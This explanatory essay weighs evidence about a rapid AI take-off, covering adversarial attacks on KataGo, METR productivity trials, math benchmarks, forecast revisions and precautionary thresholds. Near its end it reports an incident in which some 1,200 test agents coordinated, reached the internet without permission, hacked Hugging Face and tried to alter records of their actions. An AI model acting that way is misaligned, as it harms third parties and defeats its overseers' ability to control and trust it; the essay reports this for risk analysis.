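Experts at first underestimated progress in Go. According to Fortune (2016), they hadn't expected a program to beat a human professional for at least a decade, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a European champion. In March 2016, AlphaGo also beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* declared that "an era is over and a new one is beginning," because computers had now surpassed people in the last of the classical board games.

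Go had been solved in the engineering sense for ordinary games, and later programs became much stronger than any person. But it has never been solved in the mathematical sense, which requires knowing perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even a superhuman program must have weaknesses somewhere, and people were able to exploit one surprisingly easily.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most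 of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones. The adversary wasn't good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one series. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, quotes Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, as saying that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

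KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and researchers then trained new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also built their own version of KataGo by alternating attack and defense for nine rounds. The table shows the results of the ring attack, using a different adversary against each new version of KataGo.

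| Version of KataGo | Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest network in 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, with some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng's version after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

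KataGo is much stronger than the best people even when it searches only 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million can take more than an hour. The defenses worked against attacks that KataGo had already faced. Tseng's final version beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of that version's compute, won 81 percent of games when the final version searched 512 positions per move. A different network architecture didn't help either. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring, which people easily learn to avoid. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute, but nobody had done it by 2024.

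### Why success on typical cases can mislead

Suppose a Go program badly misjudges one position in a million. In games of 200 moves against ordinary opponents, it meets such a position about once in 5,000 games, so its record looks almost perfect. An opponent who knows how to reach such a position can win most of the time, even though the program's average strength is the same.

A large fleet of cars will encounter rare cases even without an opponent looking for them. If something dangerous happens on one ride in a million, there is a 99.9 percent chance that it won't happen in a demonstration of 1,000 rides. At Waymo's pace in California, it would happen about every 20 days. Musk could have seen many excellent drives in 2015 and still known very little about the problems that would take up the next decade.

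Failures matter less in AI research than in driving, so AI that performs well on typical problems might still speed up research enormously. KataGo became far better than humans at ordinary play despite its weakness, so the Go case is poor evidence that a take-off would be slow.

Wang's result is better evidence about the scores that automated researchers would rely on. A search for the highest score works rather like Wang's adversary, because it finds whatever flaws the score has. Suppose one idea in a thousand exploits such a flaw and scores higher than any real improvement. A person who tests 20 ideas has about a 2 percent chance of finding one. A company that tests 10,000 will find about ten, all of them at the top of its ranking. A measure that worked well for human researchers for years could therefore fail soon after research is automated, and the company might think it was making rapid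 progress.

### Programmers who felt faster

By early 2025, many people believed that AI tools were already making programmers much faster. This was a claim about engineering, but forecasters use gains in programming to predict when AI will take over AI R&D. METR tested the claim in a randomized trial.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent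 saving and machine learning experts 38 percent.

These developers knew their code extremely well and worked on large projects with high standards, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help the same people. The lasting lesson is that experienced developers misjudged whether AI had sped up or slowed down their own work.

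The measured slowdown was soon out of date. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 others, and has since tried other methods.

| Evidence | What METR compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | Time per task with and without AI | 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| Later trial, returning developers | The same | 18% shorter (range 38% shorter to 9% longer) |
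| Later trial, new developers | The same | 4% shorter (range 15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Survey, May 2026 | People's own estimates of their speed with AI | 3 times as fast (median) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | People using a newer or an older AI model | 1.8 times as fast with the newer one |

METR (2026) considers the later trial unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helped most. Some people also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

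Surveys don't have this problem, but they depend on the kind of judgment that was wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) found tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains people reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when Becker's developers were working more slowly with it. The respondents were different people answering a different question, but the comparison is a reason for caution.

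The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large gain on a task close to real AI research, but the experiment compares one AI model with another on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure the total gain over working without AI.

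### From faster work to finished products

AI can speed up part of a job much more than it increases the finished output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent. The developers started 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software, and there was no matching rise in app store downloads or reviews.

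Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one cause in data from 718 companies. When companies adopted AI agents, people took longer to review each code change, wrote more comments on it and sent more code back for revision. Developers who said they were writing code much faster may well have been right, but their colleagues had to check that code.

Benchmarks can hide this gap because their tasks are clearly defined and graded automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models did on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although two led its index of AI capabilities. Work from one small organization is a narrow test, and its standard may be demanding.

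METR's assessment of Anthropic's research partly avoids the problem by measuring how fast the models improved instead of how busy the staff were. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of that evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Mathematics fell sooner than expected

In mathematics, people have mostly erred by underestimating AI progress. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. At the time, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones he had seen to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch AI later added an even harder set, Tier 4. When that set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it.

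By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had managed, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models. The rise from 5 percent in 2025 took 14 months. Someone who concluded from the 2025 score that research-level mathematics was far away would have been badly wrong, though the low score was a reasonable basis for that conclusion.

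As with Go, solving these problems was an engineering achievement that didn't require a theory of how the model did it. The achievement was more complete than Waymo's, because a benchmark has a fixed list of problems and a model can solve all of them, whereas Waymo's cars keep encountering new streets.

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The philosopher Dan Williams cites this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) as a sign that people who expected rapid progress seem to have been more accurate about AI's abilities.

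Someone who had trusted two forecasters equally, one who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance and one who gave it 20 percent, should now favor the second by almost nine to one. But a good forecaster who gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 40 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so the Olympiad result alone can't show that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI progress. The miss is more worrying because AI questions are related, and someone who underestimates the general pace will tend to miss many of them in the same direction.

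Some of the accurate forecasts were specific. Williams points to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. One successful scenario is a small sample, though, and people are more likely to discuss an old forecast if it came true.

### A forecast that moved both ways

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. In December 2025, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

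The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027. These forecasts concern somewhat different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but the direction is clear. The group had lowered its estimate of the early speed-up from AI in 2025, but the actual speed-up turned out to be higher than its model allowed.

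Revising forecasts both earlier and later isn't a sign of bias, because forecasters who could tell which way the next evidence would push them should have moved already. The size of the changes is more revealing. Mowshowitz explains that when people extend an exponential trend, a small change in how fast it accelerates can greatly change the date they predict.

A forecaster can move a predicted date by more than two years just by drawing the trend from a different stretch of METR's time-horizon data. Suppose automating research requires AI to handle tasks 100 times as long as it can now, which takes between six and seven doublings of the time horizon. That would take nearly four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it has on average since 2019, but only 20 months if it doubles every three months. The AI Futures Project has twice moved its date by about two years in the space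 of 19 months, so its current date may well move by another year or two.

### How the choice of cases shapes the record

Counting these cases would not reliably show how often AI problems declared solved turned out to be solved, because people remember them for being surprising. Suppose experts declare 100 problems solved and are right about 80 of them. If writers later recall half of the mistakes but only a tenth of the successes, their list will contain 10 mistakes and 8 successes. Mistakes will make up about 56 percent of the list, even though the experts were wrong only 20 percent of the time.

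Skeptics tend to list Musk's self-driving cars and the Go programs, while people who expect a take-off list the Olympiad and FrontierMath. Both lists are accurate. Calculating a fair rate would require predictions collected before the results were known, each with a deadline and a clear test. Forecasting tournaments come closest, but they include few questions about whether AI can do a whole job.

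The results also depend on when the count is made. In 2020, a skeptic could have cited self-driving cars as a simple example of a failed promise, but by 2026 passengers were taking 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. A later count will find fewer failed promises and more failed doubts, because a claim that AI will eventually do something has no deadline, while a claim that it won't do so within ten years can be proven wrong at any point in that decade.

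Some predictions are too vague to count as right or wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. He later said that the figure was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Yet Chan and colleagues' figure for Anthropic's approved code was "over 80 percent" in May 2026, eight months after the latest date he had predicted. Readers can count this as a failure or as a good forecast that was somewhat early, depending on how skeptical they are.

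Even a perfect count would be of limited use for forecasting take-off, because nobody has automated a whole field of research before. Much of the forecast depends on which earlier problem is used as a comparison. Driving might be a good choice if the last few tasks in AI research are as hard to automate as handling unusual traffic, but mathematics would be better if companies can turn most of the work into problems with checkable answers.

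### Responsible skepticism

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics but thinks many of them have defended the wrong position. Responsible skeptics, in his sense, accept that AI is progressing rapidly. They don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it already has, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stop improving. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.

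The skeptics doubt that AI will soon take over its own improvement, quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans and transform the world shortly afterwards. They expect each of these steps to be slower, and superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, than the people predicting it suppose. Williams thinks their best arguments challenge the speed and scale of the change but not its direction. He doesn't consider any of the arguments decisive, so he wants skeptics to admit that the other side might be right and to give that possibility weight in public decisions.

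One general reason for skepticism is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, since crazy things rarely happen. This is a sensible starting point, but the result depends on what counts as crazy. In 2022, an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal within three years seemed crazy enough to be given a probability of 2.3 percent. The rule works better against the claim that superintelligence will transform the whole world within a few years, which would be unprecedented, than against the next step in a trend that has continued for years.

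A forecast that gets the direction right is of little use without a date. Musk was right about the direction of self-driving cars in 2015, but a city that had stopped building parking garages because of him would have regretted it. "Slower than they think" is just as hard to test as "soon". Ege Erdil's skepticism is more useful because anyone can check his predictions about video games and laundry-folding robots at the end of 2027. If AI falls short of them, even he will have been too optimistic.

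## What misplaced confidence does to a risk assessment

Someone who gives a rapid take-off a 2 percent chance usually has an argument for that figure, for example that AI can't improve deep learning very far without a theory of how it works. The 2 percent is the chance of a take-off if this argument is right. Since the argument may be wrong, the overall chance could be several times higher. Similarly, people who are 80 percent sure of a take-off may be overconfident, because their argument could also be wrong.

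Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. They were writing about physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any forecast that depends on an argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

When forecasters estimate the chance of an event X, they usually report only P(X | A), the chance of X if their argument is sound (A). They can allow for mistakes in parts of the argument, but they need another argument to estimate the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

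Correcting for possible mistakes in an argument matters most when the probability it estimates is tiny. For the safety report on RHIC, an American particle collider, physicists calculated that the chance of creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the physicists' estimate.

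The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. But the physicists' argument had never justified so much confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

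### Correcting a skeptic and a believer

Let X be a rapid take-off before the end of 2030. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of take-off if the argument is sound | 2% | 80% |
| Chance that the argument fails | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of take-off if it fails | 30% | 15% |
| Corrected chance of take-off | 7.6% | 47.5% |

The skeptic's corrected figure is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.076, and the believer's is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.475. The believer's argument is more likely to fail because it has more steps. An argument with seven steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, holds about 48 percent of the time. The 0.15 in the believer's figure covers take-offs by some other route, such as the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.

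Most of the skeptic's corrected risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if a sound argument ruled out a take-off entirely, the total risk would only fall from 7.6 to 6 percent. To keep the total below 3 percent, the skeptic would have to be more than 96 percent sure that the argument is sound, and few arguments about deep learning deserve that much confidence.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can, in general, lower a probability estimate as easily as raise it, but they point out that an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that an event is nearly certain almost always lower the event's estimated probability.

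A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a take-off would be if the argument fails. If the skeptic puts that chance at 5 percent instead of 30, the total is 2.6 percent, and at 60 percent it is 13.6 percent. But the skeptic can't avoid choosing a number, because keeping the overall estimate at 2 percent means assuming that a take-off would be just as unlikely if the argument were wrong.

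### How good arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model of the asteroid and any other bodies that matter, and calculate their paths. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have an independent 95 percent chance of being good enough, the prediction has about an 86 percent chance of being sound.

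People make calculation errors even when they try hard to avoid them. In hospitals, where a wrong number can kill, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dose error. Hoffmann's team made this kind of mistake when they fitted the Chinchilla curve with an optimizer that stopped too early.

A theory can fail because of something nobody has discovered. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, so checking his calculations more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error.

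The history of nuclear weapons shows that models fail even where the theory is excellent. During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Neither the first test, in July 1945, nor any test since has ignited the atmosphere.

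On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

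Skilled physicists who knew the stakes got one of the two calculations right and the other badly wrong, though two cases are too few to establish how often experts are wrong. The question about the atmosphere was also easier in one respect, because the physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, whereas the bomb's designers had to add up every important source of energy.

A skeptic who argues that scarce compute limits a take-off is attempting something like the wartime calculation, because one can put a limit on the speed of research without an exact forecast. But that limit depends on how well researchers can replace compute, which nobody has measured well. Forecasters who name a year for superhuman AI are in the position of the bomb's designers, with much less theory to work with. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, had made the speed-up of late 2026 look very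 unlikely.

### Why several arguments may fail together

Physicists made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's giant particle accelerator, by offering several arguments, each meant to hold even if the previous one failed. They first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, and charged ones produced naturally by cosmic rays should already have done any damage they could. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

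Skeptics about take-off also have three arguments, based on immature theory, scarce compute and scarce data. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, all three would fail less than 1 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, because each assumes that automated researchers will face much the same obstacles as people. A system that found a far better learning algorithm might overcome the shortages of data and compute at once. If there is a 10 percent chance of a discovery that undermines all three arguments, they have at least a 10 percent chance of failing together, and adding more arguments that the same discovery would undermine doesn't change that.

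The forecasts for 2027 that rely on one company's data have the same weakness, since any mistake in the data would affect them all.

### Immature theory affects the risk twice

So far, X has been a take-off, but people mostly care about whether it ends in disaster. That risk is the chance of an early take-off multiplied by the chance that it goes badly. Suppose someone starts with 30 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second:

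0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060

They then learn how poorly researchers understand deep learning. They decide that this makes an early take-off half as likely. But it also weakens any assurance that the resulting systems would be safe, so they raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 30 percent:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

Halving the chance of an early take-off lowered the risk by only a quarter. If they had raised the chance of disaster to 40 percent, the risk wouldn't have fallen at all. These numbers are also invented, but anyone who uses immature theory as a reason to worry less has to account for both effects.

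A delayed take-off still carries some risk. If the other 15 percentage points move to later years, and better theory has cut the chance of disaster to 10 percent by then, they add 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, which brings the total back to 6 percent. Delay reduces the overall risk only if people use the extra time well enough, or if the take-off never comes.

Some evidence already suggests that companies can't reliably contain their systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. At the time, people still did much of the research and could investigate afterwards.

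*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

Trial and error has already made neural networks far more capable without a theory of how they work. This weakens the objection that a system too poorly understood to be safe is also too poorly understood to become very powerful. But trial and error can make networks safe only to the extent that tests reveal the failures that matter.

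### Why testing may not be enough for safety

*Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, explains how a model could do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. The inputs might change, an attacker might write the worst possible prompt, or the training reward might be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. A good theory of learning could help predict which behaviors carry over to new situations.

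Without such a theory, developers depend on tests, and even a perfect test result supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a system completes 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without a dangerous failure. With 95 percent confidence, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it could still fail dangerously nearly 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the system can recognize a test or if people later trust it with tasks that no earlier system could do.

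This is the main reason for wanting a mathematical basis for safety. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Massachusetts, says testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot show that important classes of failure are absent. Its founders are Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher who left OpenAI's safety systems team, and the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

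They want to repeat what happened in cryptography. People used to invent a code, wait for somebody to break it, and then patch it. Later, researchers defined security precisely and designed systems that met those definitions under stated mathematical assumptions.

Those guarantees hold only as long as their assumptions do. AI safety is also harder to define than cryptographic security. Cryptographers can specify what an attacker must not learn, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to society. RESI expects some of its results to be proofs that certain goals are impossible, which would help governments decide what to allow.

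An earlier proposal relied even more heavily on proof. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing would be too unreliable to certify systems able to exploit situations beyond human experience. The paper suggested building mathematical models of the world that people could audit, then proving that an AI system would avoid harm within those models.

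A computer can check a proof, so this approach could nearly eliminate mistakes in calculation. But the model of the world could still omit something important, as the Castle Bravo designers' model did. A proof of safety therefore needs the same correction as any other argument, though it would help to know exactly which assumptions to worry about.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in July 2026, is the best-known person now calling for more mathematics in AI safety. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence". In September, he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches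 AI safety institute*, writes that the institute will develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI. In December, Tsimerman (2026) argued in a *Time* essay, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, that mathematics is critical to rigorously understanding the foundations of a technology.

Tsimerman's project is a sensible response to immature theory, but it may come too late if the forecasts that make it urgent are right. The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Tsimerman plans to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long, and says the institute would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened. On whether its approach is fast enough, RESI says "it has to be", which is a reason to hurry but not evidence that the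 approach will succeed. It adds that partial results can improve present systems and that its researchers will use AI tools throughout.

Better theory could also bring a take-off closer. The mathematics of wide networks has already reduced the compute needed to tune large models, and a theory that predicted which training methods worked would help any company that is automating its research. In the example with two factors, suppose new theory raised the chance of an early take-off from 15 to 20 percent and cut the chance that it ends in disaster from 30 to 20 percent. The overall risk would fall only from 4.5 to 4 percent. Where researchers can separate safety research from a general theory of deep learning, safety research seems a better use of the time.

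### What each mistake would cost

Governments and companies can make the mistake of taking drastic action against a take-off that isn't coming, or of failing to prepare for a real one.

The obvious harm from a false alarm is slower progress. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades earlier. If no explosion is coming, slowing AI gives up only part of its ordinary benefits, but some people would still die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped find.

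Hasty rules can also favor the wrong people or miss the danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly written powers to slow research at every company except a favored one. A rule that covered only very large training runs would miss the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, which might run on a single gaming processor. Legislators who passed such a rule might believe they had dealt with the problem.

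Misplaced confidence also damages credibility. A government that stopped frontier research in 2027 because it expected a take-off that never came would find it much harder to do so again in 2035, even with better evidence.

False alarms can also increase the danger. Chan and colleagues note that if one country seems about to gain a decisive military lead through AI, its rivals might threaten or take preemptive action. They might do so even if the country is not close to such a lead. Companies that expect a winner-takes-all race also have a reason to cut back on safety work, whether or not they are right to expect one.

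Being unprepared could be much worse because some defenses can't be sped up as easily as the threats. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Legal protections against an abuse of power can take years to establish. As people do less of the research, Chan and colleagues argue, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. They think a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

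They also give reasons to expect a milder outcome. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. AI could also speed up safety research, and new technologies would still require slow experiments, scarce materials and regulatory approval.

### How likely a take-off has to be

Someone can compare these mistakes without knowing their exact size. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and let M be how much worse off the world would be if a take-off came without the measure than with it. If the chance of a take-off is p, the measure is worth taking when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

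p > F / (F + M)

If being unprepared costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent. Applying the formula to the invented skeptic and believer shows what overconfidence does to their decisions:

| Measure | M divided by F | Worth taking above | Skeptic (2%, corrected to 7.6%) | Believer (80%, corrected to 47.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 19 | 5% | No, then yes | Yes both times |
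| Moderate | 4 | 20% | No both times | Yes both times |
| Drastic | 1 | 50% | No both times | Yes, then no |

Overconfidence leads the skeptic to reject a small precaution that is worth taking and the believer to demand a drastic one that isn't. Once both correct their overconfidence, they agree about these two precautions but still disagree about a moderate one.

Immature theory also affects the thresholds. If it raises the chance that a take-off ends in disaster from 20 to 30 percent, and the moderate measure would still prevent the same share of disasters, M grows by half and the threshold for that measure falls from 20 to about 14 percent. A skeptic who thinks a take-off is less likely because nobody understands deep learning should therefore also accept a lower threshold for preparing.

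The title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) summarizes well how the formula treats large disasters. The greater the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a precaution. Critics of alarm can object that this reasoning justifies too many precautions. If M includes human extinction, it may be millions of times larger than F, and almost any precaution becomes worthwhile because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance.

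Ord and colleagues face the same objection from somebody who is afraid that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. Skeptics can't use that reply to ignore a take-off, which has a plausible mechanism, but they can use it against drastic measures that could cause a disaster of their own. Suppose a ban on large training runs would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but had a 1 percent chance of starting an equally bad war. The risk of war would cancel half of the ban's benefit, however high the stakes, because both disasters count equally.

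Critics also have good reason to distrust the inputs, because nobody can measure M and the people estimating p often work for companies whose value depends on investors believing in rapid progress. Attention is also limited, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics' case is strongest against measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and useful only if a take-off comes, and much weaker against measures that cost little or would also help with existing AI.

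### Preparing under either forecast

Companies are already facing such decisions. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their internal models can be safely released. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but we can't tell from that how many employees agree, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, some of the sources have presumably worked with systems that outsiders can't examine.

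Keeping such a model inside the company wouldn't prevent a take-off, because companies use new systems in their own research first. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of this research without anyone outside knowing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule that applies only once a model is released would therefore take effect too late.

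Chan and colleagues' first priority is to find out what is happening. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and which incidents involve internal systems. Independent auditors could check the reports or work inside some companies.

Skeptics should want these reports too, since they could show that no take-off is under way. Suppose the chance of a take-off is 30 percent, and the reports would contain a warning sign in 80 percent of cases where a take-off is coming and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. A warning sign would raise the chance to 63 percent, enough to justify the drastic measure in the table. Without a warning sign, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and even the moderate measure would no longer be worthwhile.

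Several of the other proposals would be useful even if AI progressed slowly. Better medical countermeasures against AI-designed diseases could help with natural epidemics. Air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would make incidents like the one at Hugging Face less likely. Chan and colleagues also want governments to publish key information about the AI they use and to give citizens access to systems that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses, and both measures would be valuable with today's AI.

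If no take-off is coming, limits on how much a company's systems may improve within a given period would mostly hold back useful technology. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the measures they propose in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, rather than impose them all at once. For example, officials could work out with data center operators how to pause particular AI research workloads, and engineers could develop ways to verify an international agreement before anyone signs one. This preparation is far less disruptive than a pause, so justifying it takes much less confidence that a take-off is coming.

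But waiting for evidence works only if there is time to act on it. In the earlier example with returns to research of 1.5, progress became ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. If a legislature waited for clear signs of that acceleration and then took two years to pass a law, the fastest part would be over before it passed. A skeptic who wants to postpone drastic measures until the evidence is stronger therefore has a good reason to support passing a law now that states the conditions for using them.
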